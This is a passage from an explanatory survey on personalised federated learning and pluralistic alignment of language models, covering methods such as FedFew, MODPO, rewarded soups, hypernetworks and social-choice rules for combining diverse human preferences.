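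We can do better if clients differ only in their preferences. In the running example, every client's ideal lies between 0 and 1. If we space K models so that no point in that range is more than 1/(2K) from the nearest one, no client's regret exceeds 1/(4K²). Three models keep every regret below 0.028, however many clients there are.

Using a few models still leaves conflicts inside each group. If a fourth client with an ideal of 0.5 joined the example and the server kept two models, total regret would be lowest with the new client and B sharing a model at t = 0.65. B would then have a regret of 0.0225, and justifying that compromise over any other would require a welfare function for the pair.

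### FedFew's results with three models

Guo and colleagues compared FedFew with eight other federated methods. The table shows average accuracy across clients for FedAvg, IFCA (which trains one model per cluster), the best of the eight methods on each dataset, and FedFew.

| Dataset | FedAvg | IFCA | Best other method | FedFew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 clients | 61.4% | 77.3% | 88.4% | 88.2% |
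| CIFAR-100, 20 clients | 31.1% | 29.8% | 46.7% | 53.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 10 clients | 13.5% | 15.2% | 27.2% | 30.3% |
| News articles, 20 clients | 88.9% | 90.6% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Skin lesions, 6 medical centres | 64.7% | 53.6% | 69.5% | 69.6% |

At the worst-served medical centre, FedFew reached 55.4%, compared with 41.1% for training alone and 23.2% for IFCA. The best competing method reached 54.2%, so FedFew improved only slightly on methods that already personalise.

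It is less clear that having three models produced these gains. When Guo and colleagues tried one to ten models on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 91.3%, and a single model scored highest. They suggest that the clients' images were similar enough for one model and that larger sets of models were harder to train. FedAvg reached only 61.2% on the same data, so FedFew's lead of about 30 points there can't have come from the number of models. The clients in FedFew's tests also differed only in their data, so none of the tests resembles A1 and B.

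### Does personalisation need several starting points?

A federation can also use shared training only as a starting point and let each client fine-tune the result. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, tested this on reward models and found that when clients disagree, a single starting point for all of them was better than a separate one for each group.

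The clients in the first test were 34 real annotators, who had made 144,502 comparisons of summaries. The second test used 40 artificial clients in four equal groups, who preferred elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. Kim trained either one shared model or three to five cluster models and measured how well each client's fine-tuned copy predicted that client's choices.

Before fine-tuning, the single model was right about half the time on the artificial data. It scored over 60% in two groups and under 40% in the other two, and the cluster models did better in every group. After about ten local updates, the single model did better than the cluster models in all four groups, and better than models trained on the true groups. On the real annotators' data, it was ahead both before and after fine-tuning.

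The running example shows why an early lead can disappear quickly. If each local step halves the distance to a client's ideal, B's regret from a shared start at t = 0.333 falls from 0.218 to 0.003 in three steps. This explains how the single model could catch up with the cluster models but not how it overtook them, so it must also have learned something more useful. One reason may be that only five clients took part in each round. The single model received all five updates, while with four learned clusters, each cluster model received just over one on average.

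The single federated model also beat one that Kim trained centrally on everyone's comparisons. Kim suggests that central training mixes contradictory preferences in every batch, while each federated client first learns from its own comparisons. The federated model's advantage grew as clients took more local steps between rounds of averaging, which fits this explanation.

By contrast, APO, the method of Yang and colleagues, scored higher with several starting points than FedAvg did with one. APO forms four or eight clusters, trains a starting point for each and refines it so that a few local examples are enough to adapt it. On the chatbot data with Llama-3.2-3B, its average preference-weighted score was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for FedAvg. On a second dataset, the scores were 0.79 and 0.74.

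APO groups clients first by which objective has the largest weighted loss at a common reference model, and then by how each client's balance between objectives needs to change. At t = 0.5 in the running example, the first objective has the largest weighted loss for A1 and A2, and the second has the largest for B. Grouping clients this way gave a slightly better average score than grouping them by their weights alone (0.72 versus 0.70).

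The amount of local data may explain the disagreement. APO's clients had 20 examples each, while Kim's artificial clients had 1,200 for training. Kim's single model moved ahead after ten updates with batches of 16, or 160 comparisons in total. But APO's extra refinement could also explain its lead, so a fair test would require the same refinement for both kinds of starting point and varying amounts of local data.

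### Models that take the preference as an input

A single set of parameters can serve clients with different preferences if the preference is part of the input. In the running example, the formula t = 1 − w gives any client's ideal t from its weight w on the first objective.

A hypernetwork is a neural network that learns such a formula and outputs the parameters of another network. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Ye and Tang, 2025) uses one to balance accuracy against fairness between demographic groups. Its method, HetPFL, averages a shared feature extractor across clients, while each client's hypernetwork produces the final part of that client's classifier. During training, HetPFL samples many preference vectors and minimises a Tchebycheff formula for each.

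Here the formula divides each loss by its preference number instead of multiplying by it, so a larger number leads to a larger loss, the reverse of how the weights work in the running example. Entering (0.1, 0.9) would give t = 0.25, the Tchebycheff answer for A1.

HetPFL also learns which preferences each client should train on. It measures how much hypervolume a client's set of models would lose without each model, and samples preferences similar to those of the most valuable models more often. After training, the server learns how to combine the clients' hypernetworks for each preference. For this step, clients send features extracted from their data, which reveal more about the data than a model update does.

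In tests on four datasets, HetPFL had the highest hypervolume both on clients' own data and on the combined data. Most of the seven competing methods don't learn a whole front, so hypervolume favours HetPFL, which generated 1,000 models for each evaluation. PraFFL, an earlier hypernetwork method, is a fairer comparison. On the combined census data, HetPFL scored 0.846 and PraFFL 0.750, but on bank marketing data HetPFL led by only 0.898 to 0.895. On criminal-justice records, where the front has a gap, HetPFL concentrated on the ends rather than the middle.

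Users of a hypernetwork must still state their preferences. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents FedVPA-GP, a method that is meant to infer them from comparisons instead. A small encoder turns the difference between preferred and rejected answers into a vector of 32 numbers, which adjusts a shared reward model. The server then trains a language model that takes the same vector as an input.

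When data is scarce, such encoders tend to give every client nearly the same vector. To counter this, FedVPA-GP estimates each client's vector partly from those of other clients, with learned weights that favour similar ones. It also adds a loss that pushes the vectors of different client groups towards right angles to each other.

In the tests, half the clients had only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half had only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers against those of a fixed baseline. With 100 clients and Gemma-2B, FedVPA-GP won 60.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 92.5% on harmlessness, while FedBiscuit won 43.4% and 76.1%. In another test, win rates were only two to three points lower for clients who had not taken part in training than for those who had. When only two of ten clients wanted harmlessness, FedVPA-GP still won 87.2% of comparisons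 on it, compared with 70.2% for FedBiscuit.

These are large gains, but the published formula for the reward model doesn't explain them. It adds an adjustment that depends only on the vector. If a client has one fixed vector, the adjustment is the same for every pair of answers, so it can favour whichever answer comes first but not whichever is more helpful. During training, the encoder computes a new vector from each pair and the label showing which answer the client preferred, so it is unclear how far the vectors represent lasting preferences. A better test would hold each client's vector fixed and use pairs of answers on which clients disagree.

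### When participants share the consequences

All these methods assume that a client's loss depends only on the model it uses. That is reasonable for a keyboard or a writing assistant, but not for a policy that all clients share. Three hospitals can each train a model to rank patients for a donated kidney, but only one patient can receive it, so the hospitals must still agree on how to combine their rankings.

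Separate models can recreate the problem they were meant to solve. Suppose each client in the running example chooses its own t between 0 and 1, but the average applies to everyone, as when three districts set the rules for a jointly funded service. A1 and A2 choose 0 to pull the average down, and B chooses 1 to pull it up. The average is 0.333, the same result as when all three exaggerate their weights to influence one shared model.

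In other cases, clients share only some of the consequences. Hospitals that transfer patients to one another may have difficulties when their models disagree. Suppose A1 and A2 use a model at a, B uses one at b, and the disagreement costs the group c(a − b)² on top of the clients' regrets. The lowest total cost is then at these values:

| Cost of disagreement, c | Model for A1 and A2 | Model for B |
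|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As the penalty for disagreement grows, the best pair of models moves towards the single utilitarian compromise. Training separate models does not settle how to divide that penalty between the clients, which is another social choice.

In public services, people may also object to separate models even when the models work. If each district had its own model for awarding benefits, two people with identical records could get different decisions because of where they live. The applicants would have good reason to complain, even if each district had the model it wanted.

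A model may also affect people who are not clients. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could create filter bubbles, in which models reinforce their users' harmful biases. A user might have no regret about such a model while it harms other people. Giving every client its ideal model does not help those people unless the training objective or a common rule accounts for their losses.

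## Pluralistic alignment and models with adjustable trade-offs

A single language model can serve people who disagree without settling on one compromise, because it can give them different answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic, each of which produces a different kind of mathematical object.

- **Overton pluralism** produces a set. The model presents every reasonable answer, meaning one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or the support of a sizeable part of the population. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. In the running example, the model would tell each client about both t = 0.1 and t = 0.8.
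- **Steerable pluralism** produces a point on the Pareto front that the user picks. The user names a perspective, group or value, and the model answers faithfully from it. A1 and A2 would get 0.1, and B would get 0.8.
- **Distributional pluralism** produces a lottery. The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Every client would get 0.1 two thirds of the time and 0.8 one third of the time.

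### Presenting a set of answers

A set of answers is useful to someone who wants advice and can make the final choice, but not to a drone, which can fly only one route.

Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and keeping those with support above a threshold. In the running example, B's ideal would pass a threshold of 30% but not one of 40%. If the threshold is too low, the model may present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

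*Modular Pluralism*, an early system, combined the answers of several community-specific models and needed another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to cover the range of views by itself. Overton pluralism is still the least studied of the three kinds. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that pursue a stated kind of pluralism for a stated group of people, and only four concern Overton pluralism. All four treat the population as a whole, so none checks whether the range is right for a particular country or subgroup.

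### When lotteries help and when they hurt

In the running example, the lottery that matches the population is worse for everyone than the utilitarian compromise:

| | Expected loss of A1 and of A2 | Expected loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1 two thirds of the time, t = 0.8 one third | 0.253 | 0.487 |
| t = 1/3 every time | 0.144 | 0.378 |

The lottery increases each client's expected loss by 0.109, which is the variance of t. The average t is 1/3 in both rows, but the losses are convex in t, so variation around the average increases them.

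On a non-convex front, a lottery can beat the available compromise, as a coin toss between the fast and frugal drone models did. But a lottery that matches the population may leave some people worse off than the compromise would. If two thirds of the operators care only about speed and the rest only about energy, the matching lottery picks the fast model two thirds of the time. Its expected energy loss is then 0.67, so the energy-minded operators would prefer the middling model, which has a loss of 0.6.

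Sometimes matching the population is the whole purpose, as when researchers test a survey on a model before asking real people. Fairness is another argument for it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that any single answer to a controversial question leaves out relevant considerations, which counts against giving the same answer every time.

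It is unclear, though, which population a general chatbot should match. Sorensen and colleagues add that the model would repeat common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) similarly objects that inequality shapes the opinions people report, so a model that reproduces them faithfully can perpetuate existing exclusions while looking neutral.

A model that matches the population as a whole can also be badly wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one with 80% support for an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall support of 50%.

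Ordinary alignment training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models with survey respondents, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. For Gemma-7B, alignment training increased the distance from American respondents from 0.36 to 0.52, and from Japanese respondents from 0.33 to 0.51. American and Japanese respondents were only 0.26 apart, about half the aligned model's distance from either group. All five tested models moved away from the survey answers, although GPT-3 barely moved for two of the three countries. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

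*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) replaces the single reward model with a collection to preserve disagreement among annotators. For any two answers, the share of reward models that score the first higher must equal the share of annotators who prefer it. A small collection can match these shares approximately, and the method doesn't require knowing who gave which judgement. Each reward model leads to its own policy, so a system can draw a policy at random or show several answers.

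However, matching the split on every pair doesn't determine the lottery. If half of the annotators rank three answers x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them y, x, z and the other half z, x, y. If each policy gives its top-ranked answer, the first collection never produces y and the second never produces x.

### Training a model for each setting

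A steerable system needs models at different points on the Pareto front. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces MODPO, which produces these models by training with several different weightings of the objectives. MODPO extends DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference comparisons, to more than one objective.

DPO relies on a fact about training with a penalty. Suppose a model π maximises a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point π₀. At the optimum,

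r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + c,

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The model's own probabilities therefore reveal the reward.

With two objectives, the reward is w r₁ + (1−w) r₂. Take a pair in which someone preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ on the first objective. If we write the equation for both answers and subtract, c disappears, and solving for the difference in r₁ gives

r₁(y⁺) − r₁(y⁻) = (1/w)(βd − (1−w)m).

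Here, d is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of y⁺ over y⁻, and m is r₂(y⁺) − r₂(y⁻), which comes from a reward model for the second objective. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks y⁺ with a probability of σ of this difference. MODPO therefore minimises the average of

−log σ((1/w)(βd − (1−w)m)).

At w = 1, this is ordinary DPO.

Suppose one answer scores a point higher than another on both helpfulness and harmfulness. At w = 0.5 the two differences cancel, so the model keeps its original odds between the two answers. Above 0.5 it shifts towards the more helpful answer, and below 0.5 towards the less harmful one.

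MODPO trains the reward model for the second objective only once. Each weighting then takes one training run, which uses about as much computation as DPO. In theory, this gives the same result as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on safety and long answers, MODPO's Pareto fronts were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning, with about a third of the computation. The effect of the weights still depends on the scales of the rewards, as in any weighted sum.

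### Blending parameters

An older shortcut needs only one run per objective. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters in proportions λ chosen by the user. They worked from two hypotheses:

1. On every reward, the blended model scores at least as high as the weighted average of the copies' scores. In other words, blending is never worse than a lottery over the copies.
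2. The blends are Pareto optimal, so sliding λ from 0 to 1 traces out the front.

Both depend on a shared pretrained starting point, which keeps the copies close together. FedAvg needs a common starting point for a similar reason.

In the running example, both hypotheses hold exactly. Training on each loss alone gives t = 0 and t = 1, and a blend with a share w of the first copy gives t = 1−w, the ideal for a client with weight w. But if the second loss were 4(1−t)², a client with equal weights would want t = 0.8, while an equal blend would still give 0.5. The blends would still cover the whole front, but the client would have to set λ, the first copy's share, to 0.2 to get its ideal. When the preference alone is a poor guide, Rame and colleagues suggest choosing λ by testing on examples.

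In their experiments on two summarisation tasks, blends of two copies of LLaMA-7B gave nearly the same front as a separate run for each weight. On news, the area between the front and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for the blends and 0.340 for the separate runs. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the blends and 1.186 for the separate runs.

### Which objectives need a dial?

An adjustable weight is useful only if the objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether two cheap measurements could predict conflict before any MODPO training:

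- The **conflict rate** is the share of answer pairs for which the two objectives favour different answers, leaving out ties.
- The **score correlation** shows whether the starting model's more helpful answers also score higher on the other objective.

They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives, four from the HelpSteer dataset, where people had scored the answers, and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored them. For verbosity, they trained some models towards longer answers and others towards shorter ones. They trained Llama-2-7B on HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B on UltraFeedback with five or six weightings of the objectives, and a reward model scored each trained model's answers to 400 prompts.

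| Second objective | Scored by | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both objectives clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.027 | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | People | 0.067 | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.202 | 0.10 | Two of five |
| Verbosity | People | 0.226 | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| Concision | People | 0.774 | 0.16 | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.181 | 0.85 | None |
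| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.88 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.192 | 0.81 | None |

On the human-scored data, with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. Since both scores rose together, there is no need for an adjustable trade-off between these two objectives. However, the gains at every weight depended on keeping nearly all the training pairs. When a shorter length limit removed two thirds of them, both scores fell below the starting model's at the higher weights.

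Concision clearly traded off against helpfulness. Average answer length rose from 41 words at w = 0.1 to 217 at w = 0.8, while helpfulness rose from 0.573 to 0.696. Even so, at w = 0.4 the answers were less than half as long as the starting model's (84 words on average, compared with 202) and about as helpful (0.628 compared with 0.621).

On the GPT-4-scored data, the measurements wrongly predicted joint improvement. Conflict was low and correlation was high, but the second objective got worse at every weight. The trained models had become long-winded and repetitive. The most long-winded model averaged about 970 words per answer, and nearly all of its answers repeated some four-word sequence.

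Tsoi and Dönmez then had the same models generate new answers under settings that discourage repetition. The answers were 59% shorter on average, and scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Compared with the starting model under the same settings, both objectives now improved at every weight for honesty and for instruction-following, but truthfulness still fell. Answers on the human-scored data also became much shorter, but their scores barely changed.

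Most of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text. The same reward model scored both versions, so it is unclear whether the new answers were better or the reward model just penalizes repetition. An independent judge could settle this. Each model was also trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Covering the settings in between

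In a second experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez studied helpfulness and harmlessness, which do conflict. They trained models at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then tested two ways of serving users who wanted 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. One method uses the nearest trained model. The other blends the parameters of the two neighbouring models, as in rewarded soups. The table shows the average gap between each method's scores and those of a model trained directly at the requested weight. The averages exclude 0.5.

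| Method | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models (0, 0.5 and 1) | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Blend of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Between weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the directly trained models varied by about 5 points in helpfulness and 9 in harmfulness, so the blends were usable approximations. None of the methods reliably matched direct training.

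However, direct training is a doubtful standard here. At weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the directly trained model was both less helpful and more harmful than a neighbour trained at a different weight. For example, the model trained at 0.9 scored 4.75 for helpfulness and 11.97 for harmfulness, while the one trained at 0.8 scored 5.80 and 11.76. At 0.3, the blend beat the directly trained model on both scores. An operator should therefore label the settings by how the models behave in tests, and drop any model that another one dominates.

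### What users of a dial cannot decide for themselves

Preferences still have to be combined even if each user can choose a trade-off, because individual users can't set the limits on those choices for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues recommend customisation within such limits, and they make a good case for it. Training that ties a model to one set of values makes it less useful to people who don't share them, and many language models have leaned towards the views of wealthy, liberal Americans.

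Someone also has to choose the objectives. A model that lets users adjust only the trade-off between speed and energy use doesn't help a drone operator who worries about noise. Some philosophers object to adjustable trade-offs because they think certain values can't be measured on a common scale. As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, trade-off steering is incompatible with that view, as is most of machine learning.

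The range of t that the operator allows determines whose preferences can be met. If the operator in the running example allowed only values from 0.2 to 0.6, A1 and A2 would have a regret of 0.01 and B would have a regret of 0.04. Safety can be a good reason for such limits. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that an adjustable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness can also make a model less safe, and the people harmed may not be its users.

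If the dial's default is t = 1/3 and half of the users like B never change it, the average regret in that group is 0.109, half of what it would be without a dial. The operator still has to choose the default, and the welfare functions and voting rules select different values for it, just as they do for a single shared model.

Some decisions can't vary between users. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives the examples of a model's constitution (its written principles), a shared safety policy and a public standard for evaluation.

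For such decisions, Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use explicit methods from social choice. When developers fit a reward model, the rule for combining people's judgements is hidden in the training procedure. An explicit process could be fairer, draw on more people's knowledge and win wider acceptance. They propose several places to put it:

- A jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and a voting rule combines the rankings before anyone trains a reward model.
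- A model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and a welfare function combines the predictions.
- The system holds a simulated vote among candidate answers every time a user asks something. A rule that elects several winners could even supply the set of answers for an Overton response.

An explicit rule can still be controversial. Conitzer and colleagues construct an election with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and the ranked pairs method each elect a different winner. Making the rule explicit lets people see which rule decided the result and argue about it.

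### Choices made before anyone votes

Decisions about collecting and processing feedback also affect whose values a model learns. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to gender-related prompts. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

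The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on different versions of these ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

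Technical choices made a larger difference to toxicity:

| How the researchers prepared the ratings | Change in toxicity score from the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Keep every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating at random | −0.146 |
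| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Replacing a majority vote with all the ratings lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The extra training data from keeping every rating can't explain most of the reduction, because averaging the ratings worked almost as well and leaves one label per answer, as majority voting does. The result for unanimous ratings is weaker evidence, because only about 15% of the answers had them.

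The training method mattered too. With both objectives in the training data, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by 0.020. DPO on toxicity ratings alone lowered it by 0.243, so adding the second objective made the reduction smaller, without a statistically significant gain in emotional awareness.

Ali and colleagues' results show that majority voting discards useful information, and they conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. However, lower toxicity, as rated by one AI judge, doesn't establish whether people in the minority thought the model represented them better. Each group would have to rate the trained models to determine that.

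### When values change

Even a fair procedure can become outdated. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites an earlier warning that a spread of answers may be pluralistic at one time but not later. Widely used AI systems could cause value lock-in by continuing to apply old values and discouraging people from revising them. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) asks us to imagine that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had succeeded in building AI and given it the values of their time.

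Retraining a model whenever values shift would be expensive, so Freedman proposes a jury that can change while most of the system stays fixed:

1. Learn a small number of shared reward functions from many people's comparisons. Each person then needs only a short list of weights on these functions, much like the clients' preference weights in the running example, except that some can be negative.
2. For each question, have the language model propose several answers. A jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
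3. From time to time, ask new people a few of the original questions, estimate their weights and add them to the jury.

Freedman tested the idea on invented annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-set weights on six moral values, such as care, loyalty and authority. Juries of 30 voted on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries equally, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions.

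On the other two, gender equality and marriage, the most frequent winner over 200 random draws of the jury depended on the voting rule. The 16th-century jury's answer won most often under plurality and instant-runoff voting, although on marriage it won less than half of the draws. Under Borda and Copeland, the 20th-century jury's answer won most often. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the other jurors did, so they probably gained from rules that depend on first choices. Freedman made up the weights, so the experiment illustrates how the procedure works but provides little evidence about real moral change.

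Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can drift from the population if it consists of everyone recruited in the last ω rounds. The distance between their preferences is at most the sum of three errors: the error in estimating jurors' weights, the error from having a finite jury, and a staleness error of

(ω − 1)δ/2,

where δ is the most that the population's preferences can move in one round. With δ = 0.02, a window of five rounds adds at most 0.04 and a window of 21 rounds at most 0.2. A longer window gives a larger jury but an older one.

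This guarantee covers only changes that the original reward functions can express. If people came to care about something that none of those functions measures, such as animal welfare, refreshing the jury would not let new jurors vote for it. The jury also chooses only among answers that the language model proposes. To avoid lock-in, an operator would occasionally have to relearn the reward functions and check whether the proposed answers still cover what people want.
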